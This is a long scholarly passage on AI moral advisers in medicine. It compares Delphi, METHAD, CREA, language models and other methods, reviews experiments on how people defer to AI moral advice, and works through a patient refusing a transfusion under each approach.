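The last influence is the prompt, the text a model receives when someone uses it. A hospital could instruct a model to apply the four principles of medical ethics, while a company could instruct the same model never to recommend for or against a treatment. The user's wording matters too. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which models tended to answer "no" more often than "yes" even when the situation was logically identical. Users therefore cannot easily tell how much of a model's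 answer comes from millions of anonymous writers, how much from the raters or the company, and how much from their own wording.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* reports that the developers of Delphi, a 2021 system that makes moral judgements, trained it on 1.7 million examples from four existing collections. These covered social norms, everyday moral judgements, short moral stories and social prejudice. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, had supplied the judgements, and the developers used them unchanged.

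*A Word on Machine Ethics* presumes that Delphi's developers trained it in the usual way, which is to look for the model that gives the highest total of log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all the examples. Here *p*(*j* | *s*) is the probability the model assigns to the crowdworker's judgement *j* of the situation *s*. Suppose 100 crowdworkers judge the same act, and 70 call it wrong and 30 acceptable. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of *p*, the total is 70 log *p* + 30 log(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = 0.7. A perfectly trained model would thus reproduce the split in the crowd. *A Word on Machine Ethics* similarly concludes that Delphi can at best give roughly the result of polling the people who supplied its data. If the program then displays only the more probable answer, the user reads "it's wrong" and doesn't learn that 30 of the 100 crowdworkers found the act acceptable.

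### Verdicts, personal standards and questions

Delphi gives its user a verdict, but a moral adviser doesn't have to. In 2020 the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers sorted proposals for moral advisers into three classes, and *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* uses the same three. The table gives an invented reply from each class of adviser about the 78-year-old man on dialysis.

| Design | What the user supplies | Possible reply |
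|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict | The facts of the case | "Withdraw the dialysis." |
| Applies the user's own standards | The facts and the user's principles | "If comfort matters more to you than a longer life, withdraw the dialysis." |
| Asks questions | The facts and a first opinion | "Would you still continue if his daughter wanted to stop?" |

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed the best-known design of the second kind, five years before ChatGPT appeared. They started from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Their adviser would share these qualities but take its principles from the user. Moral experts would also set some fixed limits, such as never recommending killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu hope the advice would make people reconsider their principles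 as well as their actions. For example, the adviser might tell someone who wants to be more altruistic that they should donate most of their spare income, and that person would then have to ask how altruistic they want to be.

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object that the fixed limits would conflict with reasonable principles. A ban on racial discrimination might rule out a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses, and a ban on all violence would forbid tackling an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu expect such cases to be rare, but Liu and colleagues reply that moral values conflict every day.

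They object mainly that people have no stable set of values to enter. What someone cares about changes with experience, with how a choice is framed and with the other options on offer, so a user could never record their "true" values free of bias. The kidney surveys partly support this, since people departed from their usual answer to difficult comparisons about one time in eight. Liu and colleagues regard this flexibility as a useful feature of human thought, and sometimes it is. A doctor might give more weight to autonomy after learning something from a patient's letters, or less weight merely because the patient is rude. An adviser that held the doctor to last month's settings would treat both changes as errors, whereas a language model could at least ask the doctor what had changed.

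Lara and Deckers propose a "Socratic assistant" whose work would consist of questioning the user. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara writes that it would do this continuously, to develop users' own ability to check whether beliefs are factually, conceptually, logically and ethically sound. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* adds that the assistant would supply information and point out flaws in an argument, without being committed in advance to any ethical theory.

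That neutrality would be difficult to achieve. An assistant that first asks how much pain the man on dialysis is in directs the team towards his welfare, while one that first asks what he used to say about hospitals directs them towards his wishes. Testing whether a belief is ethically sound also requires some standard of ethical soundness. A questioning adviser still leaves the user more to do than the other two designs, and the user can see and reject a leading question more easily than a hidden weight.

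### ChatGPT, METHAD and a refused caesarean

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave it a case in which a woman in labour at 36 weeks needs a caesarean because of a complication that could endanger her and the baby, but she insists on a vaginal delivery. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles but did not recommend either course. It advised staff to consider the best interests of both the woman and the baby and to weigh these against the other principles.

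Meier, who led the work on METHAD, uses this case to compare the two systems. He thinks ChatGPT handled beneficence and justice well but made serious mistakes about non-maleficence and autonomy. It repeatedly confused what the patient wanted with what was medically advisable. Worse, its answer implied that overriding a refusal that endangers only the woman is ethically the same as overriding one that also endangers the baby. In Meier's view, preventing harm can outweigh autonomy only when the baby is also at risk, because the baby is a third party who cannot yet make decisions. If only the woman is at risk, she has the same right to refuse as an adult Jehovah's Witness who declines a transfusion.

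Meier's view of the second situation is disputable. English courts, for instance, have held that a competent woman may refuse a caesarean even if the baby will die. But whichever view is right, an adviser should point out the difference between the situations, because the dispute is about what that difference justifies.

METHAD also mishandled refusals by competent patients at first, but its developers could find and fill the gap in its training cases. A hospital that buys access to a commercial chatbot usually cannot do that. It can change the prompt, but then has to check whether the change worked.

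Meier does not compare METHAD and ChatGPT numerically because their inputs and outputs differ so much. He prefers METHAD for its definite recommendations and readable weights, and notes that companies often restrict chatbots from giving definite ethical advice. ChatGPT can offer reasons, but they do not necessarily reflect what produced the answer, and it sometimes presents invented information as fact. Attaching a chatbot to METHAD would not supply the verbal reasons Meier wants, because the chatbot could write a persuasive justification for an output of 0.7 that had nothing to do with how the network reached it.

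The evidence about ChatGPT comes from one case with a 2023 model. Developers have replaced that model several times since, and Meier warns that its failings may not recur in later models. The case illustrates how a fluent, well-organised answer can hide a serious mistake, but it does not show how often a model in use in late 2026 would make one.

### An adviser made of several agents

Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, tested five newer commercial models, though with their extended reasoning turned off. They combined the models into an adviser called CREA, which follows a 20-step procedure based on reflective equilibrium and on the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how people revise their ideas when experience does not fit them. CREA divides the work between six agents, which here means language-model programs with fixed roles:

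- The orchestration agent controls the order of the steps.
- The cognitive agent (steps 1–6) forms an intuitive verdict and compares it with relevant ethical principles. If they agree, it writes a decision and the process jumps to step 18.
- The reflective agent (steps 7–15) takes over if they conflict. It explores other principles and counterarguments, then scores the reasons for and against each possible verdict. If it finds no way to adjust either the verdict or the principles, the process stops with an explanation.
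- The equilibration agent (steps 16–17) adopts a verdict if the points in its favour exceed the points against it by at least 30. Otherwise it makes further adjustments.
- The evaluation agent (steps 18–20) checks the result for consistency, justification and likely outcomes.
- The measurement agent grades the finished advice.

In the fuller versions, all five models contribute at five of the steps. One model writes a draft, the others answer independently, and the first combines the answers and records which model each came from. The fullest version can also consult online encyclopedias of philosophy and an archive of CREA's past cases.

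CREA can write new principles, which Beisbart and colleagues' model of reflective equilibrium cannot do. It could propose "follow a fully autonomous wish, and otherwise keep the patient alive", the compromise missing from the doctor's list of sentences in that example. Unlike that model, however, CREA does not produce a score that anyone can recalculate, because language models award the points for and against each verdict. The 30-point margin is central to CREA's conflict rule, and Kim and Ahn acknowledge that they chose it during pilot runs without an independent ethical justification. They did not test how a different margin would change the results.

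The experiment tested four versions of CREA on 20 dilemmas, half about human relations and half about AI. Each of five models served as the lead model five times on each dilemma, for a total of 500 runs per version. The same five models then graded all the advice on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Measure | One model, undivided | One model, several agents | Five models | Five models with reference material |
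|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4.68 | 4.63 | 4.75 | 4.81 |
| Quality of justification | 4.63 | 4.66 | 4.79 | 4.83 |
| Correct procedure | 4.57 | 3.98 | 4.07 | 4.10 |
| Fit with ethical principles | 4.11 | 4.08 | 4.21 | 4.24 |
| Average | 4.50 | 4.34 | 4.45 | 4.49 |

Dividing the work between agents did not by itself improve the advice. The procedure score dropped sharply, but probably mostly because of how the versions were graded. Graders saw all the steps of the undivided version together, but for the other versions they saw one step at a time and could not check whether it followed properly from earlier ones. Running the agents on several models instead of one brought small gains on every measure. Adding the reference material brought a little more improvement, but this may be because later runs could look up earlier runs of the same dilemma. The fullest version took 207 seconds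 per run on average and the simplest took 56, for almost the same average grade.

CREA's runs may also have involved less reflection than its design suggests. The average run had 11 to 13 steps, but a run that completes the reflective stage has at least 17. So roughly half of the runs or more must have skipped that stage or stopped early. The high grades for those runs were mostly for first intuitions that happened to match the principles.

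Kim and Ahn regard the overlap between the models that give advice and those that grade it as the most serious limitation. If all five models share a mistaken view, they will give each other high marks for it. In an earlier study of the same 20-step procedure, models gave it an average of 4.25, while five human experts, grading a smaller set of 25 runs, gave it 3.85. The experts also gave the final judgements 3.85, so they thought fairly well of the advice but graded more strictly than the models. Neither study measured whether the advice helped anyone to think.

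### How advice changes people's choices

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes between people who change their minds because the reasons convince them and people who simply defer. In the first experiment, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but both persuaded them equally in everyday dilemmas. In the second, participants interacted with a real language model, and neither its past performance nor how trustworthy they judged it affected how much it influenced them.

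In the third experiment, the model defended its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons persuaded people no better than no reasons, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide for each answer whether the advice seems good enough. They find this worrying, although it shows that people were reading the reasons. Stating the good reasons may have added little because participants could think of them themselves. The result might differ for a decision about dialysis, where the relevant considerations are less familiar.

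Wolff's doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), compares AI and human advice in four studies. In the first, 1,168 people, mostly students, took part in an experiment with nine dilemmas. Some received advice with an explanation, labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert, and a control group received no advice. Wolff wrote all the advice beforehand, so the study tests the effect of the label and the content but not of a conversation.

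Deontological advice, which favours keeping to a moral rule, raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% when it came from the AI and by 78% when it came from the human. For a typical participant and dilemma, the probability of that choice rose from about 42% to 56% or 57%. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect from either source. The type of advice explained only about 2% of the variation in people's choices. Two of the eight dilemmas in the analysis were ones Wolff classes as non-moral, including a choice between a train and a bus, so the result is not purely about moral judgement.

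The later studies also found that AI and human advisers had similar effects. In everyday dilemmas, selfish advice changed people's decisions, as did altruistic advice. When an AI and a human gave conflicting advice, people went by what the advice said and how helpful they found it, rather than who gave it. In the last study, people made a decision before seeing any advice, but they were still much less likely to keep that decision if the advice opposed it, especially in everyday situations.

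*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports a longer study, in which 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. At the end, the cadets chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 with the person (48%) changed their answers.

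The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and 16 of those returned to their original answers. Across the whole group, 19 cadets' final answers protected civilians more than their first answers had, and only one cadet's final answer protected them less.

The study is unusually realistic, but it has no group that answered three times without advice, and the two recommendations always came in the same order. Some of the second change may therefore reflect cadets returning to a view they had never really given up. Cadets explicitly deferred to the advice in no more than 8% of their written explanations. Many attributed their new choice to their own reasoning about numbers of deaths or the duties of soldiers.

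### Distrust and influence together

When researchers ask people directly, most evidence suggests that they distrust AI moral advisers. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies of over 2,600 people, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones even when the advice was identical, and particularly when the AI gave utilitarian advice. According to the University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*, people who agreed with an AI's advice still expected to disagree with it in future. Jim Everett worked on both these studies and the experiments that found people equally persuaded by language models.

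People may hand a moral decision to an AI more readily than to a person. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked participants to choose between a $5 donation that would provide one child with a mosquito net and a $7 donation that would provide seven children with vitamin A. Participants could choose for themselves or delegate the choice, to an AI in one group and to another participant in the other. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. The AI was a neural network trained on other participants' choices, not a chatbot, and participants knew nothing about how it worked.

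In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to the human. In the second, with 894 Germans and 3,949 Americans, the figures were 28% and 18%. The second experiment also compared real donations with hypothetical ones:

| Who could take over the decision | Share delegating a real donation | Share delegating a hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
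| Another participant | 15.9% | 20.7% |

Hüholt and Szech think people delegated partly to escape responsibility and adjusted their beliefs about AI to justify doing so. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. Participants who could delegate a real decision to an AI also rated its moral abilities higher than those whose decision was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale), while participants with a human delegate showed no such difference. These results fit the explanation, but the difference in ratings is small, and in the first experiment the most common reason for choosing the AI was that it would make a better decision, not that people wanted to hand over responsibility.

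People can distrust an adviser and still rely on it, because a trust rating reflects their general opinion of the adviser, while a choice depends on whether one particular recommendation seems acceptable and how much effort it would take to work out another. Landes and colleagues found both distrust and reliance in a single experiment, and so, in effect, did the study of cadets. One cadet wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", yet the robot swayed as large a share of its group as the human did.

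The adviser's label also matters more when people know they are evaluating the adviser. Knowledge at Wharton describes a comparison, begun in 2023, of advice from ChatGPT and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. Readers who did not know which was which preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time. Whether people delegate a decision depends on the alternative. More than 70% of Hüholt and Szech's participants kept the decision when an AI was available, so most may have distrusted AI even though a minority preferred it to a stranger.

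The same caution applies to what doctors say about tools they have not used. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 200 anaesthetists and 200 specialists in internal medicine in Germany about a hypothetical patient preference predictor, not a chatbot. The physicians were hesitant but did not reject the idea outright, and they had a better opinion of human ethics services. In their written comments, 146 mentioned the risk of dehumanising decisions, 55 feared that doctors would rely on the program too much, and 46 expected wrong predictions, while 122 hoped for faster decisions and 88 for more objective ones.

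If these physicians resemble the participants in the experiments, their scepticism may protect them less than they expect. A hospital that wants to measure an adviser's influence on its staff should compare their decisions with and without the advice, because asking them whether they trust the adviser could give a misleading answer.

### Losing or exercising moral skill

People who let an adviser do their moral reasoning may get worse at it through lack of practice, a loss that philosophers call moral deskilling. Lara and Deckers think the user of an adviser like Giubilini and Savulescu's would be too passive, because once the principles are in the system, the user only has to accept or reject the result. Liu and colleagues share the concern but point out that a user can also ignore the advice or ask someone else. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's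 related point that AI makes it easier to act as if one had a special form of intelligence than to become more intelligent. A doctor, for example, could produce excellent ethical justifications with a chatbot's help but be unable to do so without it.

The main reply is that the effect depends on the system's design. In *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans’ ethical decision-making*, Poszler and Lange (2024) review 45 publications and distinguish systems that recommend an outcome from systems that guide users through their own deliberation. They propose that this difference determines how much a system improves users' deliberation or deskills them. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* also presents the view that advisers should encourage users to question their assumptions instead of acting as moral authorities.

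This reply shows that deskilling is avoidable, but people would have to choose the more demanding adviser. The kidney surgeon with a few minutes to decide wants an answer, and anyone who tires of a Socratic assistant's questions can ask an ordinary chatbot for a verdict. Smaller changes to a verdict-giving adviser may not be enough. Good reasons made no difference to persuasion in the experiment by Landes and colleagues, and Wolff's participants gave way to opposing advice even after committing to a decision. *Robots in the moral loop* recommends showing competing values at the same time. That seems sensible, because a cadet who saw both recommendations together would have had to weigh them instead of responding to each in turn.

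Whether an adviser reduces someone's practice in moral reasoning also depends on what it replaces. One German physician valued ethics reviews as a chance for staff and relatives to pause and ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient wants it. A chatbot that replaced this discussion would take away that practice. But about 18% of the surveyed physicians had no access to an ethics service. For a doctor who would otherwise decide alone, a few good questions from a language model could add practice.

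A direct test would give one group of clinicians an adviser that makes recommendations, a second group an adviser that asks questions, and a third group no adviser. After several months, it would remove the advisers and compare how well each group reasons about new cases. The cadets had an adviser for three months, which was long enough for such a test, but the researchers measured only how much its advice influenced them.

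## One refusal of treatment under all seven methods

These advisers would not always give the same answer about the same patient, partly because they do not all address the same question. In the example used here, a woman of 40 is bleeding internally after a car accident. A transfusion carries little risk and would almost certainly save her, and without it she will die within hours. She understands this and nobody is pressuring her, but she refuses because of a religious belief she has held for twenty years. All the scores, weights and percentages given for her case are illustrative, not outputs from the real systems.

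### What goes in and what comes out

With MedEthEx, staff score two options: accepting the refusal and trying again to change her mind. The scores are the same as for the religious refusal of an antibiotic, including +2 on autonomy for accepting, so MedEthEx outputs "accept". Giving the blood against her will is not one of the options, so a doctor who wonders whether to start the transfusion once she loses consciousness would get no answer.

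METHAD does address it. Staff enter full capacity, adult age, a refusal, a large and likely gain in life expectancy, and a small risk. In the toy map used earlier, a benefit of 1 with a weight of 2 and a refusal with a weight of −3 give an output of 0.27, which means "do not treat". With a refusal weight of only −1, the output is 0.73, which means "treat", the kind of mistake METHAD's developers had to correct with extra training cases.

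Under the ADC model, overriding the refusal might score +1 for character, because the staff mean well, −2 for the act of forcing treatment on a competent adult, and +2 for the outcome, because she lives. A plain sum gives +1, which counts as approval, but doubling the weight of the act gives 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, which counts as disapproval. If respecting the refusal scores +1, +2 and −2, its plain sum is also +1, so both courses would get the same score and be approved. The outcome score is also disputable, since she may think life after a transfusion worse than death. Coin and Dubljević would not yet let a machine decide such a case, because some of its components are positive and others negative.

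The kidney programs have nothing to rank here, because no second patient is competing for the blood. Researchers could adapt the method by asking people about many invented refusals that vary the patient's capacity, the risk and the reason given. If the fitted scores were 3 for respecting this refusal and 1 for overriding it, the model would predict that 75% of people would respect it. Researchers could also fit the model to one doctor's answers to predict what that doctor would choose. A patient preference predictor would add nothing, because the patient can say what she wants.

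Reflective equilibrium requires the doctor's starting views, a list of principles and verdicts, and the logical links between those principles and verdicts. The doctor in the earlier example began by accepting this kind of refusal and could end up accepting or rejecting it. The method produces a whole set of views, including the verdict on this woman.

A doctor who is unsure about moral theories might have 60% confidence in a welfare view and 40% in an autonomy view. The welfare view gives 10 to treating the patient and 0 to respecting her refusal, while the autonomy view gives −20 to treating her and 5 to respecting her refusal. Following the favourite theory means treating her, because the doctor has more confidence in the welfare view. Maximising expected choiceworthiness means respecting her refusal, which scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2, while treatment scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.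 Treatment would score higher only if the doctor had more than about 71% confidence in the welfare view.

Maximin also favours respecting the refusal, because the worst score for respecting it is 0 and the worst score for treating is −20. Borda voting and variance voting both favour treatment, because with only two options each method picks the one preferred by the view in which the doctor has more confidence. The advice under MacAskill and colleagues' scheme for choosing a method therefore depends on whether a point of welfare is comparable with a point of autonomy.

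Staff using a language model describe the woman in a few sentences and choose what to ask for. The reply could be a verdict, an account of the four principles or a question, such as whether anyone has spoken to her without her relatives present. A model trained on ethics textbooks would probably defend a competent adult's right to refuse, because many of those textbooks do, but its wording and verdict could change with the prompt.

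### The assumptions side by side

The table applies the five questions from the first section to each method.

| Method | Which features does it admit? | Whose judgement does it trust? | How does it settle conflicts? | What does it output? | What counts as a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx and GenEth | Duties or features that ethicists name and score | Ethicists, where they agree | A learned rule with a minimum for each duty | The preferable option and the clause behind it | A verdict that contradicts an agreed case |
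| METHAD | Twenty answers about one patient and one treatment | Casebooks and the team's ethicists | Weights learned from their verdicts | A number from 0 to 1 | An output far from the ethicists' label |
| ADC model | Character, act and outcome | People who rate stories | No fixed rule, and the weights vary by story | A positive or negative judgement | A wrong prediction of people's ratings |
| Kidney allocation | Patient attributes that respondents accept as relevant | The public or a single surgeon | Weights learned from choices | A ranking or a predicted choice | A wrong prediction, or one that reflects ignorance, confusion or bias |
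| Reflective equilibrium | Sentences on a prepared list | The user | A weighted balance of fit, simplicity and faithfulness to the starting views | Principles and verdicts | A poor fit between the two |
| Moral Parliament Tool | Kinds of benefit that a worldview can value | The user on values, experts on facts | One of eight methods, which the user picks | A budget or a preferred option | A result that does not follow from the stated values and method |
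| Language models | Anything the user writes | Writers of the training text, raters and the company | No explicit rule | A verdict, reasons or questions | In training, an answer that raters like less |

Given the differences in the last column, the same output can be a failure for one method and a success for another. If METHAD returned 0.7 for this woman, its developers would count that as an error, because their ethicists would have chosen a label near 0. If most of the public favoured saving her life by force, a kidney-style model that predicted this would be working correctly.

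### Where the methods agree

For this woman, every method depends on the same initial human judgement, that her refusal is informed and free. In MedEthEx this judgement appears as a score of +2, in METHAD as "fully capable", in the ADC model as part of what makes forced treatment a −2, and in a chatbot's prompt as the words "she understands". If the doctor has missed that her husband threatened to leave her if she accepted blood, all the methods will start from the same error. A recommendation from four programs to accept the refusal is therefore much weaker confirmation than the same recommendation from four colleagues who have each talked to her.

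Most of the methods also give the same verdict when every consideration favours the same choice. If the woman wanted the transfusion, METHAD's output would be high and all three ADC components would be positive. Nearly all respondents would favour treating her. In the doctor's example, both broad principles and both theories in the parliament would support treatment, whichever method the doctor chose. A language model's answer would very probably be the same, although nothing in its design guarantees this.

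This agreement covers only the considerations that a method takes into account. METHAD's inputs would all still favour giving her the blood even if another patient needed the hospital's last two units just as badly.

### Where they disagree

The methods give authority to different people, who can disagree about this case without making any factual mistake. A majority of the public might want to save the woman's life even if a panel of ethicists unanimously respected her refusal. The methods that rely on the user's judgement also raise the question of who the user should be. If the woman used a chatbot or a reflective-equilibrium program, she would start from her own principles and probably end with different views from her doctor's.

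The methods also differ in whether they put values on a common scale. With METHAD's weights or a plain ADC sum, enough medical benefit can make up for a given loss of autonomy. MedEthEx sets a separate minimum for each duty, so it doesn't need a figure for how many points of benefit one point of autonomy is worth. In the parliament, this depends on the method the user chooses.

The methods also differ on whether any reason can override all others. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) expresses the contrast in a formula. In its simplified version of utilitarianism, the value of a course of action is the sum of the welfare it produces at each moment, with later moments counting for less. In its version of deontology, the value is the same sum if the action breaks no rule, and minus infinity if it does. Under a rule against treating competent adults by force, no number of extra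 years of life could justify the transfusion. MedEthEx's clause for autonomous refusals works in much the same way, whereas a weighted sum can only give a refusal a very large weight.

In a parliament that maximises expected choiceworthiness, a score of minus infinity is the most extreme source of fanaticism, because even the slightest confidence in the theory that assigns it rules out the forbidden option. Absolute rules can also rule out every option. Kanwal and colleagues note that the set of permitted actions shrinks as a program considers more people and a longer future, and may end up empty. Together, "never treat a competent adult by force" and "never let a patient die whom you could save" would leave this woman's doctor with no permitted action. A designer can avoid this by making only prohibitions absolute, since staff can obey any number of them at once by not acting. That allows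 an absolute right to refuse treatment, which only forbids staff from treating the patient, but not an absolute right to receive it, which requires them to act.

Finally, the methods differ in whether they aim to give a verdict. METHAD always gives one, while a Socratic assistant is designed to ask questions instead. For this patient, questions would probably be more useful. The law in many countries already requires staff to respect a competent refusal, so the doctor hardly needs a program to recommend it. But the doctor may have overlooked a reason to doubt that the refusal is competent or free, and questions could bring it to light.

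### Moral particularism

Most of the methods with a fixed list of features assume that a feature always counts in the same direction. Moral particularists reject this. Jonathan Dancy, who has done most to develop their view, sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Its core is the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another and make no difference in a third. The illegality of an act is usually a reason not to do it, but can be a reason to do it as a protest if the law meddles in private life. Wiping a torturer's brow would be considerate, but that gives nobody a reason to do it.

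The strongest form of particularism is the view that there are no defensible moral principles. A weaker form is the view that there may be some, but that sound moral judgement does not depend on them.

The woman's refusal can change its role in this way. As things stand, it is a strong reason not to give her blood. But if she had always accepted transfusions and began to refuse only when blood loss made her delirious, her refusal would count for little or nothing, and might even be a sign of how urgently she needs the blood. A program that gave "the patient refuses" a fixed negative weight would count the refusal equally against treatment in both cases.

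MedEthEx partly avoids this objection, because staff score how far each option respects her autonomy, not whether she said no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar defence by generalists, who think moral thought depends on principles. They argue that ordinary facts vary in their effect, but that a core of duties or virtues always counts the same way. Particularists reply with cases like the torturer's brow, in which even a virtue seems to lose its force. It is much harder to find a case in which a competent adult's refusal of an intrusion into her own body loses its force, so her refusal is weak evidence against this defence. But staff now have to notice the delirium and lower the score, so they exercise the sensitivity to context that particularists care about before the program begins.

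Another reply is that GenEth checks for contradictions. Given opposite verdicts on the two refusals, it would prompt the ethicist to add a feature for whether the patient understands her situation. Particularists agree that some difference must explain the two verdicts, but not that a judge must be able to turn it into a principle for all similar cases. They also doubt that the list of features would ever be complete. The ethicist might next need to add pressure, pain, false information and so on, and GenEth detects a gap only when somebody enters a case that exposes it. Meier and colleagues describe the same danger in METHAD. If its form had no question about losses in quality of life, the network would learn to recommend extending a patient's life by a year even if she would spend it in excruciating pain.

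Dancy also objects that some of these additions are not reasons. The woman's understanding of her situation is an enabling condition, which allows her refusal to be a reason to withhold blood but is not itself a reason to do so. A program that simply added up the features would treat it as one. If "understands" had a weight of −2 in the case for treatment, it would also count against treating a patient who understood her situation and wanted the transfusion.

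### Features that interact

Programs need not treat all features alike. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, call GenEth's representation "flat" and distinguish reasons from the considerations that change their weight. Every reason has a default weight, which an undercutter reduces to zero, an attenuator lowers and an amplifier raises. If the woman's refusal has a weight of 5 against treatment and her survival a weight of 4 in favour, the balance is against treatment. Her understanding is not itself a reason for or against treatment, but delirium would undercut her refusal, reducing its weight to 0, and the balance would then favour treatment.

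Alcaraz and colleagues tested whether a genetic algorithm could recover such weights from 200 cases. With 50 considerations, it identified the permitted actions in about 90% or more of new cases. It did about as well when they replaced 40% of the training verdicts with random ones. When they gave every consideration the same weight instead of learning the weights, the program was still right in 62% to 73% of cases. Much of its success therefore came from the information about which considerations were reasons and which modified those reasons, which a human expert would have to supply. The researchers generated all the cases at random from structures of this kind, so the results show that a program can learn the weights if morality has such a structure, but they don't show whether morality has one.

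Cousins and colleagues' model of kidney choices already allows simpler interactions. Whether interactions answer particularism depends on how many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports the generalist argument that holism is compatible with principles, as long as reasons and their modifiers behave in regular ways. For example, a competent patient's refusal might always count unless one of a few known conditions defeats it. Dancy answers that such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Even if they were, a program could use them. A more serious problem for designers is a view the encyclopedia attributes to Richard Holton, on which some principle explains each moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all. A program with a finite list would then misjudge some patients, however carefully its designers extended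 it. It might still do well on a narrow class of cases, such as refusals of blood.

### Free text as a reply to particularism

Staff can tell a language model about the delirium, the husband's threat or anything else, without being limited to a fixed list of features, and the model can treat each detail differently in different cases. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) proposes that an AI moral assistant should work in a particularist way, starting from abstract values and deriving precepts for the situation at hand. From the value of autonomy, for instance, it might derive "follow her refusal" for the competent woman and "follow what she said before the accident" for the delirious one.

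This removes the limit on what users can enter, but it does not show that the model gives each detail the right role or that it judges without principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* questions Dancy's suggestion that neural networks could help explain how people judge in a particularist way, using simple networks that classify moral cases. A network that nobody programmed with principles may still sort cases along dimensions that people could state as standards of manageable length.

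Even if particularism is true, hospitals also have a practical reason to keep a fixed rule for this case. Philosophers distinguish standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where "buy low and sell high" explains success but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice. A hospital can adopt "follow a competent adult's refusal" as a guide without claiming that it explains every case. Patients benefit from knowing in advance that staff will follow it, and a tired doctor has less freedom to decide that a particular patient is an exception.

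Particularism is a better fit for advisers that ask questions than for those that give verdicts. Dancy thinks experience teaches people what a feature might contribute to a new case, not what it must. An adviser could use past cases in the same way. It might tell the doctor that a similar refusal turned out to come from fear and ask whether this one could too.

### Factual and moral disagreements

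Anderson and Anderson ask whether ethicists who disagree have different features in mind, see different degrees of the same features or give the features different weights. Disagreements about degree are often factual. Two doctors may disagree about whether the woman will die without blood, or whether she understands that she will. Blood tests and another conversation with her could settle these questions. Researchers could also measure how consistently clinicians score the same refusal and what share of the public would respect it.

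More data would not settle which features should count. If she has two small children, two ethicists may agree on every fact about them, yet one may think the children's loss of their mother matters to the decision and the other may think it irrelevant to what staff are allowed to do to her body. More data also would not settle how heavily her refusal should count, whether it can outweigh everything else, or whether ethicists or the public should decide. Surveys cannot answer these questions because they only measure opinion.

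Other disagreements arise because some people have thought a decision through further than others. Kanwal and colleagues give the example of an online network of two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects them. A planner who looks two steps ahead penalises the extremists and the connector. A planner with identical values who looks ten steps ahead penalises only the extremists, because resentment builds up later, and this is the better choice in the long run. Similarly, a doctor who considers only tonight may want to override the refusal, while a colleague with the same concern for saving lives expects other believers to avoid the hospital if they hear about it. Further thought and evidence about what patients do could lead the two doctors to agree.

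This explanation does not cover every dispute about the woman. Kanwal and colleagues assume that there is a single correct measure of welfare and that moral theories are different ways of approximating it with limited time and computing power. Someone who thinks she has a right to refuse would deny that this right is a short cut to maximising welfare. They would still respect her refusal if a perfect forecast showed that forcing the transfusion would do more good.

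Many real disagreements are partly factual and partly moral. A test of capacity might show that the woman understands the risk of death but overestimates the risk of infection from donated blood. Further tests of her understanding can't settle whether she understands enough for her refusal to bind the staff, because that depends on how bad it is to force treatment on a competent person compared with letting someone die because of a misunderstanding.

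## How to test outputs against human moral reasoning

Researchers can test an adviser by comparing its answers with people's, but first they have to choose whose answers to use. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compare the model's judgements with a reference standard, which ranges from crowdworkers' answers to experts' verdicts.

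### Choosing a reference group

An adviser that agrees with ethicists about the woman who refuses a transfusion is following current professional standards. But *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that ethicists disagree about cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks, and that MedEthEx could not learn from two trainers who gave opposite verdicts. A test should therefore use several ethicists and record how their verdicts differ.

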